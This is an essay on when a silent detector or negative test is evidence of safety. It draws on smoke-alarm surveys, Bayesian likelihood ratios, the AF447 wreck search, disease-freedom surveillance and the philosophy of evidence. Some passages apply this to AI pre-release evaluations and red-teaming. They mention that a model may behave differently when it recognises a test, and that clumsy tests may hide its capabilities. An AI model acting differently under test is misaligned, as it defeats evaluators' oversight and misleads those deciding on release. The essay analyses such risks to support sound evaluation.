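# Smoke-detector reasoning: when a negative safety test result is evidence of safety

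## What a silent detector can and cannot tell you

A test gives a negative result when it finds nothing, either because there was nothing to find or because the test was unable to detect what was there. The result alone does not settle which. If a smoke alarm has hung in a hallway for ten years without making a sound, its silence fits a broken alarm just as well as a house in which nothing has burned.

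A detector may have stayed silent because there was no fire or because it doesn't work, and both explanations are common enough to take seriously. Interviewers from the research firm EurekaFacts visited 1,060 US households and tested 1,314 alarms for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024). Only about 7% of attempts at contact led to a completed survey, so the figures are rough. About 3% of households with smoke alarms reported an accidental fire in the previous twelve months, including fires too small for the fire department. If every household faced that same risk independently each year, about three-quarters would go a decade without a fire, and even a working alarm would have had no fire to detect. But 9% of the alarms did not work even after the interviewers tried to fix them, and another 13% worked only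 with a new battery. Among households that believed all their alarms were working, 16% had at least one that failed its first test.

Ten years of complete silence is still a little suspicious. In the same survey, 42% of households with smoke alarms said that one had gone off during the past year when there was no fire. On the same crude assumption of equal yearly risk, fewer than one household in two hundred would go ten years without such an episode. The true share must be larger because households differ, and a working alarm may stay quiet in a home where nobody fries food. Even so, an alarm that has never gone off in ten years is worth checking. It is also due for replacement anyway under the advice of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a US non-profit that publishes fire codes. According to Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire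 Prevention Week* (2024), the NFPA advises replacing every smoke alarm at ten years old, or as soon as one does not respond to a test.

AI developers run into the same problem whenever they offer a test that found nothing as a reason to release a model. Before release, they or outside evaluators set the model tasks such as breaking into a computer system, and search it for aims that nobody meant to train into it. If the model fails the tasks and the search finds no such aims, the result is like a silent detector. The model may be harmless in those respects, but the instructions may also have been too clumsy to bring out what it can do, or the testers may have searched in the wrong place. And unlike a fire, which burns the same way whether or not there is an alarm, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

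### The four outcomes

A smoke alarm, a blood test, a factory inspection, and an audit of an AI model are all *detectors* in the broad sense, because each gives a positive or negative result about some property. The property is either present or absent, and the detector either reports it or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Detector reports the property | Detector reports nothing |
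|---|---|---|
| **Property present** | Hit | Miss |
| **Property absent** | False alarm | Correct silence |

Someone who hears nothing is in the right-hand column and can't tell a miss from a correct silence. The usual measures of a detector are calculated along the rows. *Sensitivity*, written s, is the probability that the detector reports the property when it is present, estimated by dividing the hits by the total of hits and misses. (The biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced the term in 1947.) The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the probability that the detector reports the property when it is absent, estimated by dividing the false alarms by the total of false alarms and correct silences. Medical writers usually give the complement, 1 − f, which they call specificity. The chance that a house with a silent alarm is free of fire is a different quantity from either s or f. It depends on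 both of them and on the *base rate*, which is how probable the property is before anyone sees the result. Bayes' rule combines the three.

An alarm with no battery never sounds, so its false-alarm rate is zero. At the survey's rate of fires, it would also be right about whether there had been a fire in roughly 97 years out of 100. But its sensitivity is zero too, meaning it would miss every fire. For rare events, a long record of being right can completely hide this failure.

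Measuring sensitivity requires *known positives*, cases in which somebody knows that the property is present without relying on the detector. If investigators counted only the fires that an alarm had detected, every alarm would score 100%. Interviewers for the CPSC found 39 households that had had a fire in the past year and asked how they learned of it. Some had seen flames, and others had smelled burning. In 21 cases the smoke alarm had alerted them, alone or along with something else. In the other 18 nobody heard it. That gives a sensitivity of 54%.

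Most of those 18 households, however, thought that too little smoke had reached the alarm to set it off, and only 5 thought that it should have sounded. Leaving out the other 13 raises the sensitivity to 21 in 26, or 81%. These numbers are small and rest on the occupants' own judgement, and neither count includes fires that went out unnoticed under a silent alarm. The sensitivity is 81% when enough smoke reaches the alarm, but 54% for fires anywhere in the home, and someone deciding whether a silent alarm means it is safe to go to sleep needs the lower figure. NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* likewise leaves out fires too small to trigger an alarm when it puts the share that operated at 94% for hardwired alarms and 81% for battery-powered ones. Where alarms failed, the most common reason was a loss of power from a dead or missing battery or a disconnected wire.

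What counts as a false alarm also depends on which property the detector is meant to detect. Of the households whose alarm had gone off without a fire, 77% blamed cooking. An alarm set off by a smoking pan is false if the detector is meant to detect fire, but not if it is meant to detect smoke.

### Did the test run, can it detect, is the property absent?

When people say a test came back clean, they may mean that the test ran without errors, that a test able to detect the property did not detect it, or that the property is absent. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

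In the survey, 4% of alarms had no battery, so they were not testing the air. The test button is meant to catch this. According to *How can I tell if my smoke alarm is working?*, a page by the alarm manufacturer Kidde, holding the button down makes the alarm sound if the circuitry, horn and battery work. The page does not mention smoke getting into the alarm, and hearing the horn does not prove that it can.

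The survey's interviewers began with smoke for that reason. They sprayed a three-second burst of aerosol at the alarm from a foot or two away and waited ten seconds. If nothing happened, they brushed the grille with a cloth, sprayed for five seconds and waited again. They pressed the button only if the alarm was still silent. If the button then produced a sound, they were instructed to set the alarm aside as having an "inoperable sensor". A successful button test after a failed smoke test was evidence of a faulty alarm because it showed that the power and horn worked, so the fault had to be in the part that detects smoke. If the button produced no sound either, they tried a new battery and sprayed again.

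The aerosol here is a *positive control*, a known positive that goes through the same procedure as the unknown cases to show that the procedure can detect it. The interviewers used no such control for carbon monoxide alarms or the carbon monoxide half of combined alarms. They only pressed the test button, which checks the circuit and horn without exposing the sensor to carbon monoxide. CPSC estimates from these tests that 49% of US households have at least one fully functional carbon monoxide alarm, meaning one that would alert them to the gas. If carbon monoxide sensors fail as smoke sensors do, the true figure is lower.

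Professional installers of fire systems keep the questions apart by running different tests for them. Hammerberg (2022), in *Tried and Tested*, distinguishes a functional test, which shows that the detector's signal gets through to the control unit, from a smoke entry test, which shows that smoke sets the detector off. Hammerberg ranks a further test above both, the sensitivity test, because it shows whether the detector operates within its listed range. (In the trade "sensitivity" refers to how much smoke it takes to set off the detector. That is a different quantity from the probability s, though a detector that needs far too much smoke will miss fires and so have a low s as well.)

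If the alarm has power and has sounded for the aerosol, its silence on a given night is evidence, but not proof, that the house is not on fire. A burst from a can at close range is easier to detect than a fire behind a closed door at the other end of the house, and most of the 18 households with silent alarms blamed something like distance or a closed door. A battery that was good in March may also be dead by November, so the usual advice is to test the alarm every month.

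A third of households in the survey said they never use the test button on their smoke alarms. Of these, 26% said there was no need because the alarms go off occasionally, and a couple of households said they knew theirs worked because cooking had set it off. This reasoning is rather good. Burnt toast produces real smoke, so an alarm that responds to it has passed a test that the button may not provide. But this evidence goes out of date, because an alarm that went off last winter may have had no battery since.

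### Nesse's smoke detector principle

Smoke-detector reasoning is easy to confuse with a similarly named idea in evolutionary medicine. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains why the body's defences, such as pain, cough, vomiting and anxiety, so often occur when there is no danger. The response does little harm and the danger may be fatal, so a well-regulated body produces many false alarms to avoid one miss.

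The argument has a short derivation. Let C_R be the cost of responding, C_D the cost of failing to respond when the danger is real, and p_D the probability that it is real. Assume that the response protects completely. Responding then costs C_R whether there is a danger or not. Doing nothing costs C_D if there is a danger and nothing otherwise, which comes to p_D × C_D on average. Responding is the cheaper policy whenever p_D × C_D is greater than C_R, or in other words whenever

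p_D > C_R / C_D.

Nesse applies this to a noise that might be a lion. If running away uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 in 100. Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms and nonetheless normal. That figure is correct only for noises right at the threshold. Some noises are much more likely to be lions, so the overall share of false alarms would be lower. Even so, most panics in a healthy animal can be needless, and the clinical application still holds. Doctors can often suppress a fever or a cough safely because many such responses are stronger than necessary, but suppression occasionally does great harm, as when a patient who cannot cough after surgery develops pneumonia.

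The smoke-detector principle concerns where to set a detector's threshold, which is how strong a signal must be to set it off. The principle applies to detectors that work, in the sense that stronger signals go with a greater chance of danger. How strongly silence indicates safety is a separate question, which arises at any threshold. The threshold does affect the answer, because lowering it raises both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. Silence from an alarm that a little smoke sets off is ordinarily stronger evidence of safety than silence from one that needs a roomful. But if the alarm's battery is dead, its silence is no evidence of safety at any threshold.

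Nesse's formula counts each false alarm as one wasted response, but in houses a false alarm can do much more harm because people sometimes disable the alarm afterward. Of the twelve households in the survey that had disconnected a smoke alarm, four did so because it was a nuisance when it went off. Of the nine that had removed the batteries, four said the alarm would not stop beeping or chirping. Over half of the smoke alarms nearest to a kitchen were within ten feet of the stove, closer than the recommended distance. Cooking can set off a very sensitive alarm in that position, and if someone then removes the battery, the alarm will miss every later fire.

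## How much a negative result should change a belief

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to a silent detector in terms of odds. The odds of a property are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Let p be the probability before the test. The chance that the property is present and the detector silent is p(1 − s), and the chance that the property is absent and the detector silent is (1 − p)(1 − f). Dividing the first by the second gives

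posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − s)/(1 − f).

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio of silence*. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence of absence that silence provides.

Suppose the prior is 10% and the detector never gives a false alarm, so the ratio is 1 − s. If s = 0, silence leaves the probability at 10%. If s = 0.5, the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:18, a probability of 5.3%. If s = 0.9, they fall to 1:90, a probability of 1.1%.

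False alarms make silence less informative. If the detector with s = 0.9 also sounds in half of the cases where nothing is there, silence leaves a probability of 2.2% instead of 1.1%. When s = f, the ratio is 1, however high s is. For example, an alarm that sounds on 90% of nights with a fire and 90% of nights without one is equally likely to be silent either way, so its silence is not evidence of safety.

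*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. Testers often report only their attacks' success rate, which is not enough to interpret a failure. In Kaur's invented example, one team's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. Another team's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, so even five independent failures lower the odds by less than a factor of 8.

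### When the detector may be dead

These calculations take s as known, but the detector may be dead, meaning that it never sounds. Let d be the probability of this, and let s now be the detector's sensitivity if it works. Assume no false alarms, and run the test n times. If the property is absent, the detector is certain to stay silent. If the property is present, a dead detector is also certain to stay silent, while a working one misses every time with probability (1 − s)^n. The likelihood ratio of n silences is therefore

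d + (1 − d)(1 − s)^n.

More trials shrink the second term but do nothing to the first, so the ratio never falls below d.

Suppose a detector has a 50% chance of being dead and a sensitivity of 0.9 if it works. If the prior probability of a hazard is 10%, one silence lowers it to 5.8%, and endless silence lowers it only to 5.3%. But if the detector first catches a known positive, it cannot be dead, and one silence then lowers the probability of a hazard from 10% to 1.1%. One successful check is therefore more informative than any number of further silences. If the detector misses the known positive, the chance that it is dead rises to 91%, and a later silence lowers the probability of a hazard only from 10% to 9.3%.

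The formula makes three assumptions. First, the detector is as likely to be dead when the property is present as when it is absent, which would be untrue of an alarm whose wiring burns through early in a fire. Second, it stays dead or alive throughout the trials. Third, a working detector misses independently each time. An alarm at the wrong end of the house may miss the same fire on every reading, so a thousand readings would give little more evidence than one. The calculation with the known positive also assumes that the detector still works when the real test begins and is as sensitive to the real thing as to the known positive, which may well be false.

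*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines software trials that depend on one another, as when a sudden change in driving conditions leads a self-driving car to make several mistakes in a row. In some of its scenarios, a record with no failures supports less confidence in the software than a record with a few.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, derived the dead-detector formula for a test used in cryptography. Encryption programs need large prime numbers, and the Rabin–Miller test looks for signs that a number is not prime. Each round catches a non-prime with probability at least 3/4 and never rejects a prime. The chance that a non-prime survives k rounds is thus at most 4^(−k), and 64 rounds reach the usual target of 2^(−128). But a cosmic ray can flip a bit in the computer's memory and make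 the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10^(−13) for a program that has been in memory for a month. After about 21 rounds, an ordinary miss is no more likely than that, and further rounds barely reduce the total risk, which stays more than 2^80 times the target. They recommend error-correcting memory, which lowers d.

If the detector sometimes gives false alarms, a long silence can even undo the evidence of a short one. A working detector would eventually sound by mistake, so the longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that the detector is dead. The ratio becomes

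[d + (1 − d)(1 − s)^n] / [d + (1 − d)(1 − f)^n].

With d = 0.01, s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, three silent tests lower a 10% prior to 0.17%. The probability is back up to 6.9% after fifty silent tests and almost 10% after a hundred, because by then the detector is almost certainly dead.

Gunn and colleagues found the same reversal in police line-ups. Suppose that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If the odds of guilt start out even, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect, and each identification after the third lowers it.

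A dead detector also held up the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Its two flight recorders each had a beacon designed to sound underwater. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later calculated how far this silence should lower the probability that the wreckage was in the area covered. They gave the ships a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range and each beacon a 0.8 chance of having survived the crash. If the beacons were close enough together to survive or fail as a pair, then d = 0.2, and silence multiplies the weight of each location in range by 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If each survived or failed independently, the factor is only 0.08. They averaged the two factors, counting the first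 for three-quarters, and arrived at 0.23.

In April 2011, a sonar search guided by the team's probability map found the wreck within a week, in the area that the ships had covered. A recovered beacon gave no signal when investigators connected it to a fully charged battery, so both beacons had probably failed. The factor of 0.23 had lowered the area's probability without ruling it out. Welsh (2014) pointed out in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that searchers who had crossed off the area as already searched would not have found the wreck.

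The team had better reason to trust the sonar searches of 2009 and 2010, which also failed to find the wreck. The sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, so it was clearly working. The team gave it a 0.9 chance of detecting the wreckage and cut the weight of the places it had covered to a tenth of what it had been. They were much less sure of the first six days of searching by air and ship, which had found no debris at all. This surprised them so much that they allowed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. With that allowance, the failure to find debris could reduce the weight of any location by at most 30%.

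In hindsight, Stone and colleagues would have calculated the probability of beacon failure jointly with the probability of each location. Suppose that half of the location probability lay within range of the ships and that the beacons had a 20% chance of having failed together. The ships' silence raises the chance of failure to 31%. If sonar with a sensitivity of 0.9 then searches everywhere outside that range and finds nothing, the chance of failure rises to 58%. As *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) points out, a joint calculation would have given the searchers an estimate of the probability that the beacons had failed.

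A safety argument on paper has a similar limit. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers a report that calculates the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and a more precise calculation would not reduce it. The paper recommends adding a second argument that does not share the first one's flaws. A second smoke detector can help in the same way. If each detector has an independent 50% chance of being dead, silence from both can lower a 10% prior probability of fire to 2.7%, compared with 5.3% for one alone. If the danger is a flat battery and both detectors share one, the probability cannot fall below 5.3%.

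### The base-rate trap

A detector that never sounds, like the smoke alarm with no battery, is right 99% of the time when the base rate is 1%. Its *negative predictive value*, the share of silent results in which the property is absent, is also 99%. The table compares this detector with three others at the same base rate.

| Detector | s | f | Accuracy | Negative predictive value | Likelihood ratio of silence |
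|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never sounds | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 1 |
| Sounds at random half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 99.0% | 1 |
| Catches half, no false alarms | 0.5 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| Catches 90%, some false alarms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 0.11 |

The last detector's silence is by far the most informative, yet the detector is less accurate than one that never goes off. Among 10,000 cases, it catches 90 of the 100 real ones and gives 990 false alarms. Accuracy counts each false alarm as heavily as a miss, and far more cases can produce a false alarm than a miss.

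The negative predictive value of 99% is correct, but someone who knows the base rate should already have been 99% sure that the property was absent before running the test. The value also changes with the population. At a base rate of 10%, the detector that never sounds has a negative predictive value of 90%. A tester who reports this value should therefore also report the base rate, so that readers can see how much the test added.

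### How much evidence is enough

The amount of evidence needed depends on what a mistake would cost. Kaur derives a rule for deciding whether to release an AI model. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Release is the cheaper choice on average if P(unsafe) × L is no greater than P(safe), or in other words if the posterior odds are at most 1/L. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the ratio must be no greater than

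τ = 1/(L × prior odds).

If an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, τ = 0.01. A working detector with no false alarms meets this standard after one silence if s = 0.99, or two independent silences if s = 0.9. Far more silences are needed if each trial has only a small chance of triggering the fault. If the prior probability of a fault is 10%, τ is 0.09, and a single silence at s = 0.9 gives a ratio of 0.1, which is slightly too high.

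If the detector may be dead, the rule can be impossible to satisfy, because the ratio never falls below d, however many times the detector stays silent. For example, if τ = 0.01 and there is a 5% chance that the test could never have found the fault, repeating the test will never justify release. Testers first need to show that the test works.

L is partly a judgement about whose losses count, and a company may choose a lower value than the people its model might harm would. This kind of disagreement can take fairly little extra testing to resolve. If one party's L is ten times another's, one more independent negative result at s = 0.9 makes up the difference. But more negative results can't settle a disagreement about whether the detector works at all.

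### Declaring a country free of disease

Veterinary authorities regularly have to estimate from negative tests how likely it is that a disease is absent. A country that claims to be free of an animal disease may want to restrict imports to stay free of it, and its trading partners want evidence for the claim. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that certainty would require a perfect test of every animal. Authorities instead test a sample and calculate the probability that every result would be negative if the infection were present.

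Let p be the prior probability that the country is infected and S the sensitivity of the whole surveillance system, meaning the chance that at least one of its tests finds the infection if it is present. Vets investigate each positive until they confirm it or rule it out, so they usually take the false-alarm rate of the system to be zero. An infected country gives all-negative results with probability 1 − S, and a free country always does. The total probability of silence is (1 − p) + p(1 − S), or 1 − pS, so

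P(free) = (1 − p)/(1 − p × S).

This is the earlier odds formula in another form. With p = 0.1 and S = 0.9, it gives 98.9%, which leaves the same 1.1% chance that the infection is present.

No affordable survey could reliably find a single infected fox in a whole country. Authorities therefore choose a *design prevalence*, P, the share of animals that they assume would be infected if the disease were present. If the test catches a fraction t of infected animals, the probability that at least one of N tested animals would test positive at that prevalence is S = 1 − (1 − t × P)^N. With 300 foxes, t = 0.8 and P = 1%, S is 91%, and 300 negative results raise the probability that the country is free of the disease from a prior of 50% to 92%. With P = 0.1%, S is only 21%, and the same results raise that probability only to 56%.

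*Combining information from surveys of several species* (Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues, 2011) applied the method to the fox tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis*, which can cause a fatal disease in humans. Nobody had found it in Sweden, Finland or mainland Norway. The researchers started from a 50% chance of infection in each country in January 2000 and assumed that 1% of foxes would carry the parasite if it was present. After ten years of negative results, they calculated a 99% probability that Sweden was free of the parasite, and 98% for each of the other two countries.

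In Sweden, most of this evidence came from about 3,000 foxes. Inspectors had also examined the meat of about 295,000 pigs and wild boars without finding the parasite, but those inspections added little. To detect an infection, inspectors would have had to notice liver damage they had never seen before, send in a sample and rely on laboratory staff to recognise it. The researchers estimated that this process would catch fewer than 1 in 100 infected pigs or boars.

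Wahlström and colleagues published on 11 February 2011, and Sweden reported its first case of the parasite that same month. According to *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method*, a paper on a newer test for the parasite, authorities then examined 2,985 foxes and found that about 0.1% were infected. The parasite may have arrived after 2009, or it may have been there all along at a level the survey was not designed to find. Wahlström and colleagues had raised the second possibility. When they lowered the design prevalence in foxes to 0.05%, the probability that Sweden was free of the parasite fell from 99% to 54%. The 99% figure meant that the parasite was probably not present in 1% of foxes, and they seem to have been right about that.

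Where the samples come from also matters. *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* describes a later project that collected fox droppings around sites where researchers were trapping rodents, which carry the parasite's larvae. In 2013 the project found the parasite in two regions where nobody had known whether it was present.

Software testers also struggle to tell a very rare fault from no fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) derives a cautious lower bound on the probability that a program is fault-free after a run of successes. The bound never exceeds p₁/(p₁ + p₂), however long the run, where p₁ is the prior probability that the program has no faults and p₂ is the prior probability that its failure rate is in the lowest band above zero. If p₁ and p₂ are equal, testers can never guarantee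 more than a 50% probability that the program is fault-free.

A negative survey also loses value with time, as a smoke alarm's last test does. Wahlström and colleagues allowed for the chance that an imported dog would bring the parasite into Sweden and start an outbreak. Their central estimates put that chance at about 13.5% a year, though they thought this might be too high. At that rate, a country that ends one year 99% sure of being free of the parasite starts the next only 86% sure. The EU no longer calls member states "free" of scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats. According to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, a 2013 regulation replaced the term with "negligible risk".

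### Priors for things nobody has seen

A conclusion depends more on the prior when the test is weak. Wahlström and colleagues gave the parasite a 50% chance of being present, even though nobody had ever found it in the country, to represent having no prior information. They then tried 20%, since no human cases had appeared. This made no difference to the results for the end of 2009, because by then all three countries had done sensitive surveys. But Norway had tested few foxes before 2007, and the lower prior raised its probability of freedom in those years from 47–66% to 74–81%.

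Similar cases can sometimes supply a prior. For Flight 447, Stone and colleagues used nine earlier accidents in which crews lost control at cruising altitude, and based the beacons' chance of survival on previous crashes. Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate the chance that a scientific argument is seriously flawed. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted.

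A new technology may have no similar cases to count. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on. It argues that decision-makers often have to use imprecise and disputed expert estimates, because doing nothing also has risks. This argument is a good reason to use a rough prior instead of none, but it doesn't help much when experts disagree by a factor of a hundred.

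An assessor can avoid inventing a complete prior by specifying only what the evidence supports and assuming the worst about the rest. Salako and Zhao use this method, called conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program fails at most once in 10,000 runs, and wants to know whether it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst case puts the other 10% just above one failure in 1,000, where the program would miss the standard but have the best chance of passing the tests. After 1,000 independent runs without a failure, the assessor can be at least 95.7% confident that the program meets the standard. The assessor still has to justify the initial 90%.

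Kaur's rule also gives the highest prior at which release is justified. With L = 100 and one silence from a working detector with s = 0.9 and no false alarms, that prior is about 9%. If the detector has a 50% chance of being dead, release is justified only when the prior is below 2%, however many times the detector stays silent. People who disagree about whether the prior is 1% or 5% can therefore agree to release the model in the first case, but not in the second.

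## Must the detector be shown to work first? The argument and its objections

If a detector may be dead, further silence does little to remove the doubt, but one successful trial on a known positive can remove most of it. It is tempting to conclude that a negative result deserves no weight until somebody has shown that the test can give a positive one. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Silence supports absence only if silence is more probable when the property is absent than when it is present.
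2. That requires the detector's sensitivity, s, to exceed its false-alarm rate, f.
3. People may rely on silence only if they have evidence about s.
4. Only trials on known positives supply that evidence.

The first two premises are little more than arithmetic, and the third is roughly right. The fourth is too strong, because there are other ways to learn about s.

### Absence of evidence

Silence is evidence that the property is absent if and only if s is greater than f, since that is when its likelihood ratio is below 1. If s is smaller than f, silence is evidence that the property is present. Suppose cats set off a burglar alarm on 10% of nights, and burglars nearly always disable it first, so it sounds in only 2% of burglaries. A silent night then raises the odds of a burglary by a factor of 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09.

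*Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, by the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009), uses this kind of comparison against the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If a positive result would be evidence that something is present, then s exceeds f, and a negative result must be evidence that it is absent. But the two results can differ enormously in strength. Sober's main example is a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. Finding one may be strong evidence that the species share an ancestor, while failing to find one is very weak evidence that they don't, since few organisms leave fossils and people have dug up few of those. Suppose, with invented numbers, that searchers have a 1% chance of finding such a fossil if there was a common ancestor and a 0.01% chance if there was not. Finding one would multiply the odds of common ancestry by 100, while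 failing to find one would multiply them by about 0.99.

The medical statisticians Altman and Bland seem to take the opposite side. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995) objects to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. By convention, a difference is significant if equally good treatments would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, so f is 5%. In one trial comparing a drug with vein-sealing injections for internal bleeding, the researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. That gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real, so s was also 5%. The likelihood ratio of silence was 0.95/0.95, or 1, so by Sober's own standard the non-significant result was no evidence against a difference of that size. The researchers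 nonetheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

Sober and the statisticians therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. The slogan is wrong as a general rule, but it fairly describes much medical research. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials without significant results. Only 30% of those trials were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. They also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five reached significance, yet the combined results showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Because most of the trials had not reached significance, doctors took a long time to recognize the treatment's value.

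A trial also produces more than a verdict of significant or not. Its confidence interval gives the range of differences that fit the results reasonably well. A later letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004), criticises a trial that dismissed the removal of children's adenoids as a way to prevent ear infections. The researchers had been looking for a 25-point reduction in risk, but their interval still allowed for an 18-point reduction, which might well be enough for a parent to want the operation.

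Sometimes "no evidence" means nobody has looked, or it is too early to see anything. In August 1995, Altman and Bland listed the spread of "mad cow disease" from cattle among the dangers for which people were citing an absence of evidence. Seven months later, the British government announced that the disease had probably infected humans. People can carry the infection for years before they become ill, so counting human cases in 1995 was a very insensitive test.

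### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo requires much more than s > f. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), Mayo counts a claim as severely tested to the extent that it passes a test that "probably would have found flaws, were they present". An earlier essay, *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (2004), likewise requires a very high probability that an error would have been detected if it existed. By this standard, a detector with s = 0.3 and f = 0.1 is a poor test, though for Sober its silence is still evidence because it multiplies the odds of the property by 0.78.

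Mayo also distinguishes how probable a claim is from how well it has been tested. If a smoke alarm has no battery, the claim "there was no fire here" is very probably true, but the alarm's silence does not test it at all.

Mayo's criticism of Bayesian methods matters here because the likelihood ratio of silence is a simple Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses give to the same data. Mayo (2025) argues that Bayes factors can strongly favour a claim even though little has been done to rule out its flaws. One reason is that the two hypotheses need not cover all the possibilities. Suppose half of a machine's possible faults are blatant and half are subtle, and an inspection catches 99% of the blatant ones and 5% of the subtle ones, with no false alarms. Silence then favours "no fault" over "blatant fault" by 100 to 1, but over "subtle fault" by only 1.05 to 1. The inspection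 catches 52% of all faults, so silence roughly halves the odds that the machine has one.

The other reason is selective reporting. Suppose a tester runs five independent tests, each with s = 0.5 and no false alarms, and reports only one silent result. A reader who doesn't know about the other four tests will halve the odds that the property is present. But even if the property is present, at least one of the five tests will be silent 97% of the time, so the report should hardly change the odds. A Bayesian can account for this by treating the tester's choice of what to report as part of the detector, but only if the reader knows about that choice. Testers therefore have good reason to announce their tests in advance and report every result.

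### What entitles someone to rely on silence

Suppose a doctor drops a hypodermic needle on the floor, picks it up, looks at it carefully, sees no viruses and prepares to inject a patient with it. Wykstra and Perrine (2012) use this example in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism* to illustrate the condition of reasonable epistemic access, which Stephen Wykstra proposed in 1984. Under this condition, people can claim that something appears to be so only if they can reasonably believe that, if it were not so, their situation would probably be noticeably different. The doctor can't claim that the needle appears free of viruses, because it would look the same with viruses on it.

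Wykstra was responding to an argument in the philosophy of religion by William Rowe, who described a fawn that suffers for days after a forest fire. Rowe argued that since we can see no good that would justify God in allowing this, there is probably none. Wykstra replied that if God existed, we should often expect not to see God's reasons. Whether that is true depends on what one thinks God would be like. The principle has nothing to do with religion, and many of Wykstra's critics accept it but deny that Rowe's argument violates it.

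Wykstra and Perrine distinguish between something being strong evidence and a person being entitled to regard it as strong evidence. This distinction clarifies the third premise. If an alarm works, its silence is evidence of safety, whether or not anyone has tested it. But a person cannot tell from its silence alone whether the alarm works or is dead, so they need some reason to think it works before treating the silence as reassurance.

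They also say that silence can be strong evidence of absence only if the probability of silence when the property is present is below 0.5, which means that s must be above 0.5. They intend this as a minimum. By strong evidence they mean evidence that raises a person's confidence from about 50% to about 99%. With no false alarms, that requires an s of about 0.99. At s = 0.5, silence lowers the probability of the property only from 50% to 33%.

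Justin McBrayer objects in *CORNEA and Inductive Evidence* (2009) that the condition rules out too much, because ordinary inductive evidence often fails it. Someone who knows that a lottery has a million tickets can be confident of losing, even though nothing would look different before the draw if they held the winning ticket. Wykstra and Perrine answer that the condition concerns new information that turns an undecided person into a believer. Suppose the ticket-holder is undecided because the lottery is equally likely to have one ticket or a million. If their ticket is going to win, there is almost certainly only one ticket, so the news that there are a million would be very surprising. That news therefore meets the condition. In detector terms, McBrayer's original ticket-holder is relying on the base rate, not on a test result.

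### Other ways to learn whether a detector works

In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a zoologist who studies sea life with a net that lets through anything shorter than two inches. The zoologist concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that the net could not have caught a smaller one. The zoologist replies that whatever the net cannot catch is outside the scope of the subject.

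Eddington had more sympathy for the zoologist than most people who retell the story. He was arguing that some laws of physics reflect the way physicists observe the world, and that one could discover them by studying that method instead of its results. Sober uses a version with a ten-inch mesh to make a point about evidence. Every fish in the net will be longer than ten inches whether all the fish in the lake are that long or only half of them are, so the catch does not favour either hypothesis.

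The net is also a counterexample to the fourth premise. Someone can learn that it would miss a one-inch fish by measuring the mesh, without testing it on a one-inch fish. Similarly, patients don't need contaminated needles to know that their doctor can't see viruses. But both examples show that a detector *cannot* work, which is easier than showing that one does. One gap in the mesh is enough to let the fish out, whereas high sensitivity requires every part of the detector to work.

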